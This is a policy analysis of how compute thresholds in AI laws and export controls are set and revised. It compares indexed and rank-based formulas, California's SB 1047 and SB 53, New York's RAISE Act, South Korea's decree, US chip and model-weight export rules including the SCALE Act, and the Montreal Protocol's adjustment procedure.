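Suppose a law sets its threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4's, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 are all above it. If a company then announces a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and all three models fall below it. If the law applies the current threshold to every model, their developers' duties end that day.

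The three-month periods in Kumar and Manning's version would delay this jump but not make it smaller. Their rule depends on when a developer trained a model, so older models could stay covered, but a new model as large as Claude Opus 4 would be exempt if trained in the next quarter or later.

The company with the largest run could also shift the threshold in a way that no merging company can shift GNP, because GNP adds up the activity of a whole economy while a maximum depends on a single observation. By announcing a huge run, a company could raise the threshold enough to exempt its own smaller models and its competitors', and overstating the run's compute would cost it almost nothing.

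A formula that draws on several runs reduces that influence. One option is to fit a trend to recent large runs and set the line at a tenth of the trend's current value. Another is to use the median of the five largest runs. For the trend, suppose there are 21 runs at equal intervals, and the newest is ten times as large as the steady growth of the other 20 would predict. For the median, suppose the five largest runs before the new one were 5, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

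| Line set at one-tenth of | Before the new run | After a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest run | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 10-fold |
| The fitted trend | 5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.5-fold |
| The median of the top five | 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.3-fold |

Using the median only delays the jump. Once three of the five runs reach 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 as well. By then, however, at least three companies will have reached 5 × 10^27, if the formula counts only one run per company.

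A threshold that follows a projected trend needs regular refitting. Suppose a law had started from Grok-3 in February 2025, which Epoch AI put at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and assumed fivefold growth a year. By November 2026 its threshold would have reached about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, above every run known to Epoch AI, and the law would have covered no known model. A threshold tied to the largest known run would have risen by less than a tenth over the same 21 months, perhaps partly because developers kept larger runs secret.

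A threshold based on rank doesn't need a growth rate. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute at release. A single unusually large run raises the cutoff by only one place, and a model keeps its status when larger ones follow. But the rule doesn't distinguish between a tenth-largest run that is almost as large as the largest and one that is a hundred times smaller.

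The Digital Services Act has a simpler protection against sudden release from duties. A platform loses its designation only after a full year below the threshold. Under the same rule, the AI developers in the example would have kept their duties for another year, giving the regulator time to decide whether any of the models still needed attention.

### What a steady count leaves unregulated

Indexing suits merger law because a $50 million deal matters less in an economy that has grown 2.7-fold. Applying the same formula to AI makes sense only if a model matters less once someone has trained a larger one. The main objection is that indexing keeps the number of regulated models steady while unregulated models become more capable.

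If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a model trained with as much compute as today's largest known run would fall below the line in about 17 months. After three years, the line would be at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers could then train models with 12 times the compute of today's largest run without any duties under the rule, and better methods would make those models even more capable. Kumar and Manning accept that the case for a moving line depends on whether a model's risks come from its absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

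The reply is the same argument Erben and colleagues make for a higher EU threshold. A regulator with few staff should watch the largest training runs, where it expects new abilities to appear first. After 17 months, the regulator should also know a good deal about models of any given size.

However, as GPT-5 showed, the largest runs do not always produce the newest abilities. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The example's threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP might have covered GPT-4.5 but not o1 or o3.

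The reply is also stronger for some duties than for others. The regulator learns less from testing the twentieth model of a given size than from testing the first. But protecting a model against theft is worthwhile as long as the model is dangerous, even if many larger ones exist. A law could therefore use an indexed line only as the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. If testing showed that a model was dangerous, its developer would have to keep it secure until the regulator decided that the danger had passed, even after the line had moved past the model.

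## California, New York and South Korea: who may change the number

California, New York and South Korea all set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute in their AI laws, ten times the EU's figure, and none of them adjusts it by formula. In California and New York, only the legislature can change the threshold, though a state office can recommend changes. In South Korea, the president and cabinet decide. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have let an agency reset the number every year, and the legislature removed a similar power from the bill that followed.

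### The bill that would have let an agency decide

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers of "covered models" to be able to shut a model down, follow a written safety protocol and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Until 2027, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, at market prices for cloud computing. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

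Under California's SB 1047, the state's Government Operations Agency was to issue new compute figures every year from 2027, so that the definition applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm rather than to models at the frontier. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each change. The governor would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and the legislature's leaders the other four. If the agency missed its deadline, the old figures stayed in force until it acted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, also proposed letting a state body update the definition from 2027.

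The agency could not change the cost lines, which rose each year with California's consumer price index. Since a model had to pass both tests to be covered, this limited how many models the agency could bring in by lowering the compute threshold. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The agency could have cut the compute threshold to 10^25 or even 10^24, and a newly trained model below 7 × 10^25 would still not have been covered. As inflation raised the cost line and computing got cheaper, the amount of compute a model could use without being covered would have grown.

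Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, reproduced in the same committee's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, he warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. He also asked for a framework that keeps pace with the technology. The yearly update partly met that request, but it could not address his concern about smaller models as long as the cost threshold stayed in the statute.

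### How California's legislature kept the power

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced the narrower SB 53 in 2025. It mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The committee's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a version that let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. This power was broader than the agency's under SB 1047 because the Attorney General could replace compute with another measure, such as capability. But the new definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If others seemed dangerous, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

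In September 2025 the legislature removed this power, one of several changes that the committee attributed to opponents' concerns. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the bill became law on 29 September. The statute now fixes the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, counting any compute the developer later uses to fine-tune or otherwise change the model. The stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

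California's Department of Technology, which oversees the state's computing projects, must recommend each year whether and how to update these definitions. Under the instructions reproduced on its web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", whereas SB 1047 aimed at a level of danger. But the legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", according to the bill text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

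In the committee's reading, the department may recommend a threshold based on capability, but its instructions make that harder. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute meets these criteria better than capability does. The department must also align with any federal definition that suits the act's purposes.

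Work on the first recommendations began with a public call for comments on each definition, which closed on 1 June 2026. The department also planned information sessions on how to respond. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, did not yet list one.

### New York's number and the clause it dropped

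As originally signed in December 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. According to a client alert on JD Supra, it also covered models made from these by knowledge distillation if the compute cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A distilled model could come under the act with far less than 10^26 FLOP of its own.

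The legislature replaced that text in March 2026. The current definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), keep the 10^26 line but omit the cost line and the distillation clause. Like California, New York reserves the stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), makes an office within the Department of Financial Services responsible for the act. From January 2028, the office must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders, with "recommended updates to this article, if any". It does not have to review the compute threshold in particular. The office can make rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting requirements, but the section granting this power does not mention the definitions.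 It would have trouble persuading a court that replacing a number in the statute counts as implementing it.

### South Korea's number in a presidential decree

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The National Assembly therefore chose training compute as the measure but left the government to set the threshold. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are. The companies responsible for these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have arrangements for dealing with safety incidents.

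To change the number, the Ministry of Science and ICT drafts a new decree and normally takes comments for at least 40 days. After legal and regulatory review, the draft goes to the cabinet and then to the president for signature. The Assembly does not vote on the decree. It can tell the government afterwards that a decree departs from the act, but it has to pass a law to overrule one. A draft of the first decree had been public since September 2025 when the ministry opened the formal comment period on 12 November, and the decree took effect ten weeks after that.

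An executive order can set a threshold without any statute. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI also used 10^26 FLOP and let the Commerce Department adjust the figure, a power that Inside Global Tech compares to the agency's under SB 1047. Donald Trump revoked the order, including its threshold, in January 2025.

### One finding in March

The table assumes that in March 2027 the responsible body in each place finds that models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP are as capable as those trained with more than 10^26. It ranks the arrangements from closest to the legislature to furthest from it, and treats the two abandoned California versions as if they had become law. The dates are estimates based on ordinary procedure.

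| Arrangement | Who decides | Steps after the finding | Likely earliest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Legislature and governor | The office can alert lawmakers, but its first report is not due until January 2028; lawmakers then need to pass a bill | Spring 2027 if lawmakers act at once, otherwise 2028 or later |
| California, SB 53 | Legislature and governor | The department can alert lawmakers or wait for its next report, due by January 2028; lawmakers then need to pass a bill | January 2028, or sooner with a two-thirds vote in both houses |
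| California, SB 1047 | Agency, with the board's approval | Draft regulation, 45 days of comment, board approval, legal review | About October 2027, sooner for an emergency rule |
| California, SB 53 in July 2025 | Attorney General | The same, without the board | About October 2027, sooner for an emergency rule |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | President and cabinet | Draft decree, 40 days of comment, reviews, cabinet meeting, signature | Summer 2027 |

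The EU's delegated acts would come between the second and third rows, since the Commission decides but either the Parliament or the Council can block its decision. California's Attorney General is distant from the legislature but directly elected, so the ranking does not fully capture accountability to voters.

The 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act is a precedent for a quick change. It took 80 days from its introduction on 6 January to the governor's signature on 27 March, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the governor had already negotiated its terms with lawmakers. The original bill passed in June 2025 and was signed six months later. In California, a new law normally takes effect the following January, unless two-thirds of each house vote to make it urgent. SB 53's final Senate vote would have met that requirement, which is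 27 of 40 seats.

The bodies differ in what they can change as well as in how quickly they can act. Under SB 1047 the agency could have lowered its compute line to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by the autumn, but this would have had almost no effect. Training such a model costs about $42 million at the prices assumed earlier, well below the cost line, so the agency would still have had to go back to the legislature. South Korea's government can make an effective change by lowering the number, though the decree's other conditions would then have to exclude older models. It could not drop compute and use capability alone without changing the act.

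The California and New York legislatures can change any part of their laws, including the measure and the revenue threshold. In this example they may need to change more than the compute threshold. If a company with less than $500 million in revenue trained one of the efficient models, lowering that threshold would subject it only to the lighter duties, such as publishing a short report on each new model. Of the five arrangements, only the July version of SB 53 combined a quick procedure with the freedom to choose a new measure, and even then the Attorney General could not have extended it to a small company.

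### Recommending or deciding

Supporters of the Attorney General's power argued that the law would fall behind the technology without it. Wiener said in the July analysis that the power would let the bill "keep up with technological developments" while still applying only to well-resourced companies at the frontier. A letter of support made the same point and stressed the duty to return to the legislature before covering anyone else. Both relied on the expert working group Newsom convened after the veto. The group wanted policymakers to be able to update the numbers and, if necessary, "to change the metrics altogether".

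The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups also wanted an adaptable law, and complained that a compute threshold could soon become obsolete. But they objected to letting officials without expertise in the subject decide who had to comply, and wrote that the Attorney General should by no means have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to do so. They added that the Attorney General would be allowed to issue regulations every year but not required to review the evidence every year. They suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might offer more assurance without giving away the legislature's authority, but did not recommend it.

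The objection about expertise was fair when aimed at an office of lawyers, but much weaker against SB 1047's board, which had seats for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons. The complaint about timing was also right, and SB 1047 avoided that problem by requiring new regulations every year. SB 53 requires the department to report its advice every year, but the legislature does not have to act on it. If it does not, the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP.

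Legislators have the strongest case for setting the threshold themselves when crossing it has serious consequences, because elected members should answer for a rule that can stop a company from releasing its product. California did the opposite. SB 1047 could have kept a model off the market, yet it let an agency set the compute figure. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the legislature kept control of every number. Because those duties are light, a badly set threshold would mean some extra paperwork for a developer, and the state could have let an expert body correct it each year with little risk. A legislature that wants the last word could let the recommended number take effect unless legislators object by a set date, where its constitution allows that.

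## US export limits tied to what rivals can already make

The EU's Act refers to the frontier, and California's abandoned SB 1047 referred to the danger a model posed. American export controls have often used a different standard, foreign availability, which means what a rival country can already make or buy from someone else. If the rival can get a product anyway, refusing to sell it loses American companies sales and protects nobody. On this reasoning, the limit should rise as the rival's options improve, even if the product is dangerous or American companies have since built something far better.

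The United States applied this reasoning to computers in the 1990s and to the trained parameters of AI models in January 2025. A bill before Congress would apply it to AI chips, with a formula that sets a new limit every year.

### The speed limit on computers

Fast computers are useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes, so American companies needed a licence to sell them to many countries. From 1991 the rules measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which exporters calculated from a machine's design. In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced a system with four tiers of countries. Tier 1, mostly close allies, could buy almost any computer, while tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost none. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which covered around 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

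| Announced | Line in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| October 1995 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Licences for buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same, for all buyers |
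| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The tier 3 line did not change for almost four years after October 1995. Over the next 30 months, five increases raised it 27-fold for civilian buyers.

Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart set out the test behind these decisions in a 1995 study at Stanford University. They looked for two levels of computer performance. The first is the level the government can no longer control, because machines that fast are small, cheap and widely sold, or because buyers can reach it by adding processors to a slower machine. The second is the level that important military applications require. A licence line is worth having only if some of those applications need more than the uncontrollable level, and the line should be set at or above that level. As the computer market grows, the uncontrollable level rises and the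 line has to rise with it.

Congress became uneasy after an American company sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A defence act of November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they sent any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3. If officials objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report on whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. Congress did not have to approve the change, but it could pass a law against it during those 180 days.

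The wait applied to the notification line, but the administration could change the licence lines in the table by regulation. In July 1999 it raised the military licence line to 6,500 MTOPS, while exporters still had to notify the government of sales above 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000. In the meantime Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and advertised it as a personal computer that the government classed as a weapon. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

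The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), Congress's auditor, repeatedly found the justifications weak. In 1998 it reported that the Stanford study offered little evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, and that neither the study nor the government had assessed what countries of concern could do with them. In 2000 it called the system ineffective, in part because a buyer could link many machines below the limit into one far above it. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, GAO found that the president's report still did not properly analyse military uses or the effect on security, which the 1997 law required.

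The government had relied mainly on availability, the half of the test that was easier to apply. Officials can look up which computers are on sale, but finding out what a foreign weapons laboratory needs takes intelligence work and expert judgement. A limit based on availability tends to rise as more powerful computers go on sale, regardless of the danger.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced its metric with adjusted peak performance, which counts only high-precision calculations and weights them by type of processor. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, which are specialised for scientific work, by 0.9 and that of ordinary processors by 0.3. The department set the threshold at 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. A vector machine reached it at a peak speed of about 0.83 trillion operations a second, while a cluster of ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion.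 The new metric therefore set a looser limit for clusters, which anyone could assemble from parts. The old metric had treated them much like purpose-built supercomputers.

### A line that rises when someone publishes a better model

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created the first American export control on AI models. It covered a model's weights, the parameters the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model and can more easily remove its safeguards. The control applied to any model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'", unless the developer had published the weights. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, which officials would normally refuse. Companies based in 18 partner countries could use an exception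 if they met security conditions.

The Bureau relied on foreign availability when it chose this number. It wrote that models below 10^26 operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would be ineffective. The Bureau thus set the line where it thought control could still work, although it also wrote that models below that line "have shown concerning capabilities".

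A note to the control allowed the line to move. It exempted some closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, in three steps:

1. Find the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exempt any closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

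The note added that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", in order to give exporters certainty.

Suppose a company publishes a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and the best published methods could match it with 2 × 10^26. Other developers could then export the weights of closed models trained with fewer than 2 × 10^26 operations. If researchers later found a way to match the model with 1.2 × 10^26, the threshold would stay at 2 × 10^26.

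The relevant frontier is therefore the most capable model whose weights have been published. A closed Chinese model would not move the line, however capable, but an American company could free its competitors' closed models from control by publishing its own weights. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) described this as letting the scale "float upwards" with open models. The exemption had no effect at first, because in January 2025 the Bureau knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

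The rule against lowering the number conflicts with the reason for the exemption. Suppose that in the year after the line reaches 2 × 10^26, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold. A closed model trained with 1.9 × 10^26 operations could then do what would have taken 5.7 × 10^26 with the earlier methods. It would be well ahead of the published model that set the line, so rivals could not download an equivalent, yet its developer could export it freely. The Bureau could have avoided this only by lowering the number as methods improved, which would have denied exporters the certainty it wanted to give them.

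The exemption was also hard to apply. An exporter had to know which published model was the most advanced, which benchmarks counted and how efficient the best published methods were. It could ask the Bureau to classify the model, or rely on any guidance from the Bureau or any technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. The National Law Review said that comparing a closed model with an open one might give exporters "a headache (or nightmares)".

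Even the basic count of operations was complicated. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data that a single other model had generated, the developer had to add the operations spent generating the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add its training operations too. This made it harder to use knowledge distillation to stay under the line. New York's original act also tried to cover distillation.

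For chips, the same Framework used a published timetable. Outside the 18 partner countries and the countries under arms embargo, an approved data-centre company could install up to a set amount of computing power in each country, measured in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The limit rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025, about 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, to 5,064 million in 2027. The Bureau had forecast how large a cluster of chips the most advanced models would need and set each limit about 12 months behind that forecast. Companies could look up their limits two years ahead, but an error in the forecast would have made the limits wrong. The Bureau gave no figures beyond 2027.

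### How the Framework ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the Framework and planned to rescind it. Formal repeal has been slower. The department described a planned rule as rescinding portions of the Framework. It sent that rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

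In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury took this to mean that the Framework was still legally in effect. The Framework's provisions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August, including eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, which refers to the control on model weights.

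The floating threshold therefore stayed in the code for more than a year while the department declined to enforce it. The formula was meant to give exporters certainty as models improved, but a change of government mattered far more than any published model.

### The rolling technical threshold

In an August 2025 letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, proposed what he called a rolling technical threshold for AI chip exports (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). It would let American companies sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best that China itself made "at a commercially relevant scale".

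The letter contrasted this with limits based on American technology, such as selling China the fourth-best American chip or a chip half as good as the best. Suppose the best American chip scores 40,000 on some performance measure and the best Chinese chip scores 6,000. A limit at half the American level would be 20,000, more than three times the best Chinese score. If the next American chip scored 80,000 and Chinese chips had not improved, that limit would double to 40,000, while Moolenaar's threshold would stay just above 6,000.

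Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill on 15 April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. It would cover China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and other countries under a US arms embargo, along with companies that are based in those countries or have more than a tenth of their ownership there. The limits would apply to renting chips through the cloud as well as buying them.

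1. Within 180 days the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence publish metrics for AI hardware, including processing power, the speed of connections between chips, and memory. A classified annex goes to Congress.
2. They assess the chips these countries make, how many they make, how much hardware they have and how much they want.
3. Within a year of the bill becoming law, and at least annually after that, the secretary sets an upper limit and refuses licences for anything above it. The limit can be at most 110% of the performance of the best chip that qualifies.
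4. A chip qualifies only if its makers produce enough of it, in sustained serial production, to meet at least 25% of the yearly demand for AI hardware in all the countries covered. They must design it themselves and make it in China. Prototypes don't count, and neither do Chinese designs made in a foreign factory.
5. If no chip qualifies, the secretary refuses all licences.
6. The limit cannot fall from one period to the next unless the secretary tells Congress in writing that a specific security threat makes this necessary.

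A second limit covers total AI hardware. Officials would presume against granting any licence that raised the amount in these countries, or available to their companies elsewhere, above 5% of the amount in the United States. Moolenaar's letter had proposed 10%, and only for China.

The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* (2026) listed it as still in committee in August. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session of Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

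### Three years under the formula

The table follows two or three imaginary chips, and reduces each one's performance to a single score.

| Year | Chips made in China, with the share of demand each meets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 (30%) and 9,000 (20%) | Limit of up to 6,600 |
| 2 | 6,000 (15%) and 9,000 (25%) | Limit of up to 9,900 |
| 3 | 6,000 (5%), 9,000 (24%) and 12,000 (22%) | No chip qualifies, so no licences |

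In year 1 the better chip does not change the limit, because it meets only 20% of demand. This test is stricter than the one used for computers in the 1990s. It is also more sensible, because a rival that can make only a few thousand good chips still gains a great deal from being able to buy a million.

In year 2 the better chip's share rises by five percentage points, and the highest permitted limit rises by half. In year 3 China makes better chips than ever and still meets about half its own demand, but it has spread production over three models, so American companies lose all their sales. The same would happen if five Chinese models each met 20% of demand, even though China would then need no imports.

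The bill leaves unclear how year 3 fits with the rule that the limit cannot fall. A company might argue that the limit is still 9,900 and that refusing every licence lowers it to zero. The secretary could answer that the clause on refusing all licences applies separately from the limit.

A chip can also stop qualifying because demand grows faster than its production. If production rises from 600,000 to 700,000 a year while demand grows from 2 million to 3 million, the chip's share falls from 30% to 23%, below the one-quarter threshold. American exports could cause such a fall, since one stated purpose of the bill is to crowd out Chinese chipmakers with American hardware. If that works, Chinese chips may meet less than a quarter of demand, and the secretary must then stop those exports. Chinese makers could recover until one of their chips qualified again, and the cycle would restart.

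The first limit might well have been a complete ban if the bill had applied in 2025. Moolenaar's letter cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them that year. Even if they were all the same model, they would have met 25% of demand only if the countries covered wanted no more than 800,000 chips. According to the letter, American companies were deploying around 14 million that year.

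### Does it give companies stability?

The bill's statement of policy lists "business stability" among its aims. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) also calls it a "predictable, enforceable system" based on objective metrics. A formula has some advantages over the present arrangement, in which an administration can change the limit whenever it likes. Companies would know when to expect a new limit and roughly what evidence it would depend on. A chip below last year's limit would usually still be below this year's.

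But the formula sets only a maximum, so in the first year of the example the secretary could choose any limit up to 6,600. In the second year, the limit could be anywhere from the first year's level to 9,900. A chip below the limit might still not get a licence, because the bill expressly does not direct the secretary to relax any control or approve any sale, and other restrictions, such as the government's list of blocked companies, would still apply.

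A company could not calculate next year's limit itself either. It would need to know how many chips each Chinese factory will make and how much hardware every buyer in several countries will want, and some of that evidence would be classified. This makes the limit far harder to predict than a merger threshold. A company designing a chip for the Chinese market would have to predict Chinese production at least one or two years ahead, and a small error around the 25% mark could shut it out of the whole market.

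A chipmaker might not be able to design a chip specially for China at all. To get a licence, an exporter must certify, among other things, that its sales of the hardware to any Chinese buyer are no more than half its American sales of the same hardware, measured in processing performance. A chip made specially for China has no American sales, so none could be exported there. Only chips that Americans still buy could be exported in quantity, and Americans may have little interest in chips that are barely better than Chinese ones.

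The 5% limit could matter more than the formula. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, from data on only some of the world's machines, that the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. On those figures, China alone had a fifth as much as the United States, four times the limit, so officials would presume against every licence from the first day, however good the best Chinese chip was. The limit grows with American capacity, so exports could resume if the United States built data centres much faster than its rivals, and companies would have to forecast that too.

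The text leaves the timing uncertain. Its policy statement describes an annual assessment, but the operative clause requires a report only after each "update to the metrics". The secretary cannot change the metrics until two years after the first assessment. Unless "update" only means collecting new figures, the second year's limit could be based on the first year's evidence.

### Who controls the metric

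The worked example used a single score, but the bill requires at least three metrics and does not explain how to combine them. If one Chinese chip has the most processing power and another the most memory, the bill does not make clear which is the "most capable". If each metric has its own cap, an American chip has to stay within all of them, so a chip with modest processing power but very good memory would fail.

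The 2006 change to computer controls showed that changing the metric can affect the limits as much as changing the number, so the bill gives Congress a say. The secretary must give 90 days' notice of any change to the metrics and explain how it would affect the limits. Either the House Committee on Foreign Affairs or the Senate Committee on Banking can block a modification or removal by objecting in writing within that time, but neither can block an added metric. If each metric has its own cap, the secretary could tighten the controls by adding one, but could loosen them by removing one only if neither committee objected.

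The committees' power would probably not survive a court challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision on its own, because Congress has to pass a bill through both houses and send it to the president. A single committee has an even weaker claim to that power. The 1997 law on computers avoided this problem by requiring the president to report and then wait, which gave Congress time to legislate. But the EU's treaties expressly allow such objections to delegated acts.

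### Arguments about the yardstick

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that American export controls give Chinese companies a protected market and push them to develop their own chips faster. The rolling threshold partly addresses this by letting American companies compete with Chinese chips already on sale. But a Chinese buyer has little reason to depend on a supplier whose licences may disappear after the next assessment. A chip 10% better than the local one may not be worth that risk, especially since moving software from one maker's chips to another's is expensive. Uncertainty about licences therefore affects customers as well as American sellers, and weakens the dependence that Moolenaar wants to create.

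People who want tighter controls can object that scores on paper understate the value of American chips. Moolenaar's own letter cites a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips and failed because of persistent technical problems. The bill's required metrics cover processing power, connections and memory, but not reliability or software, so an American chip that scores 6,600 might be far more than 10% better for training a large model than a Chinese chip that scores 6,000. The secretary could set a lower initial limit to allow for this, or add a metric for performance in real training runs, but someone would have to test the Chinese chips.

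Another weakness of any limit on individual chips is that it doesn't restrict the total quantity sold. GAO made this point about computers in 2000, and Moolenaar's letter warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". The 5% limit addresses this directly. If the aim is to keep rivals from training the largest models, that limit is probably the more important one, since developers train such models on many thousands of chips at once. The 110% rule then mainly determines which American products can be sold within whatever allowance remains.

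## The Montreal Protocol: tightening limits without new ratification

Treaties are harder to update than the national and EU rules discussed so far, because a new limit usually binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, the parties can tighten a limit at one of their meetings. The new limit then binds every party, including any that opposed it, without further ratification.

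The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. These chemicals include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Protocol caps how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume in a year, usually as a percentage of the country's level in an earlier base year. Thresholds in AI laws work differently, because they determine which models the duties apply to, but an AI treaty would raise the same question of who may change the number.

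The limits on CFCs tightened considerably. The original text, published by the Ozone Secretariat (the treaty's administrative office) as *Article 2*, required countries to cut their CFC consumption to half its 1986 level from July 1998. In the consolidated treaty text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the limit is zero from January 1996, apart from uses the parties agree are essential. Countries that had ratified a treaty to halve their use of CFCs therefore had to end almost all of it two and a half years before the halving was due. Developing countries that used little of them were given more time.

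### From assessment to binding limit

The treaty calls such a change an adjustment. Articles 6 and 2(9) set out the procedure.

1. The parties assess the existing controls. Under Article 6, in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, they must do this at least every four years, beginning in 1990. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.) Panels of experts report to them first, and any adjustment must rest on these assessments.
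2. The Secretariat sends the proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties must "make every effort to reach agreement by consensus".
4. If that fails, they can vote as a last resort. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting. It also needs a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
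5. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official treaty records, notifies the parties. The decision binds all of them and normally takes effect six months after the notice.

Article 2(9) contains no opt-out. A government that cannot accept an adjustment can leave the treaty, but its withdrawal takes effect only after a year.

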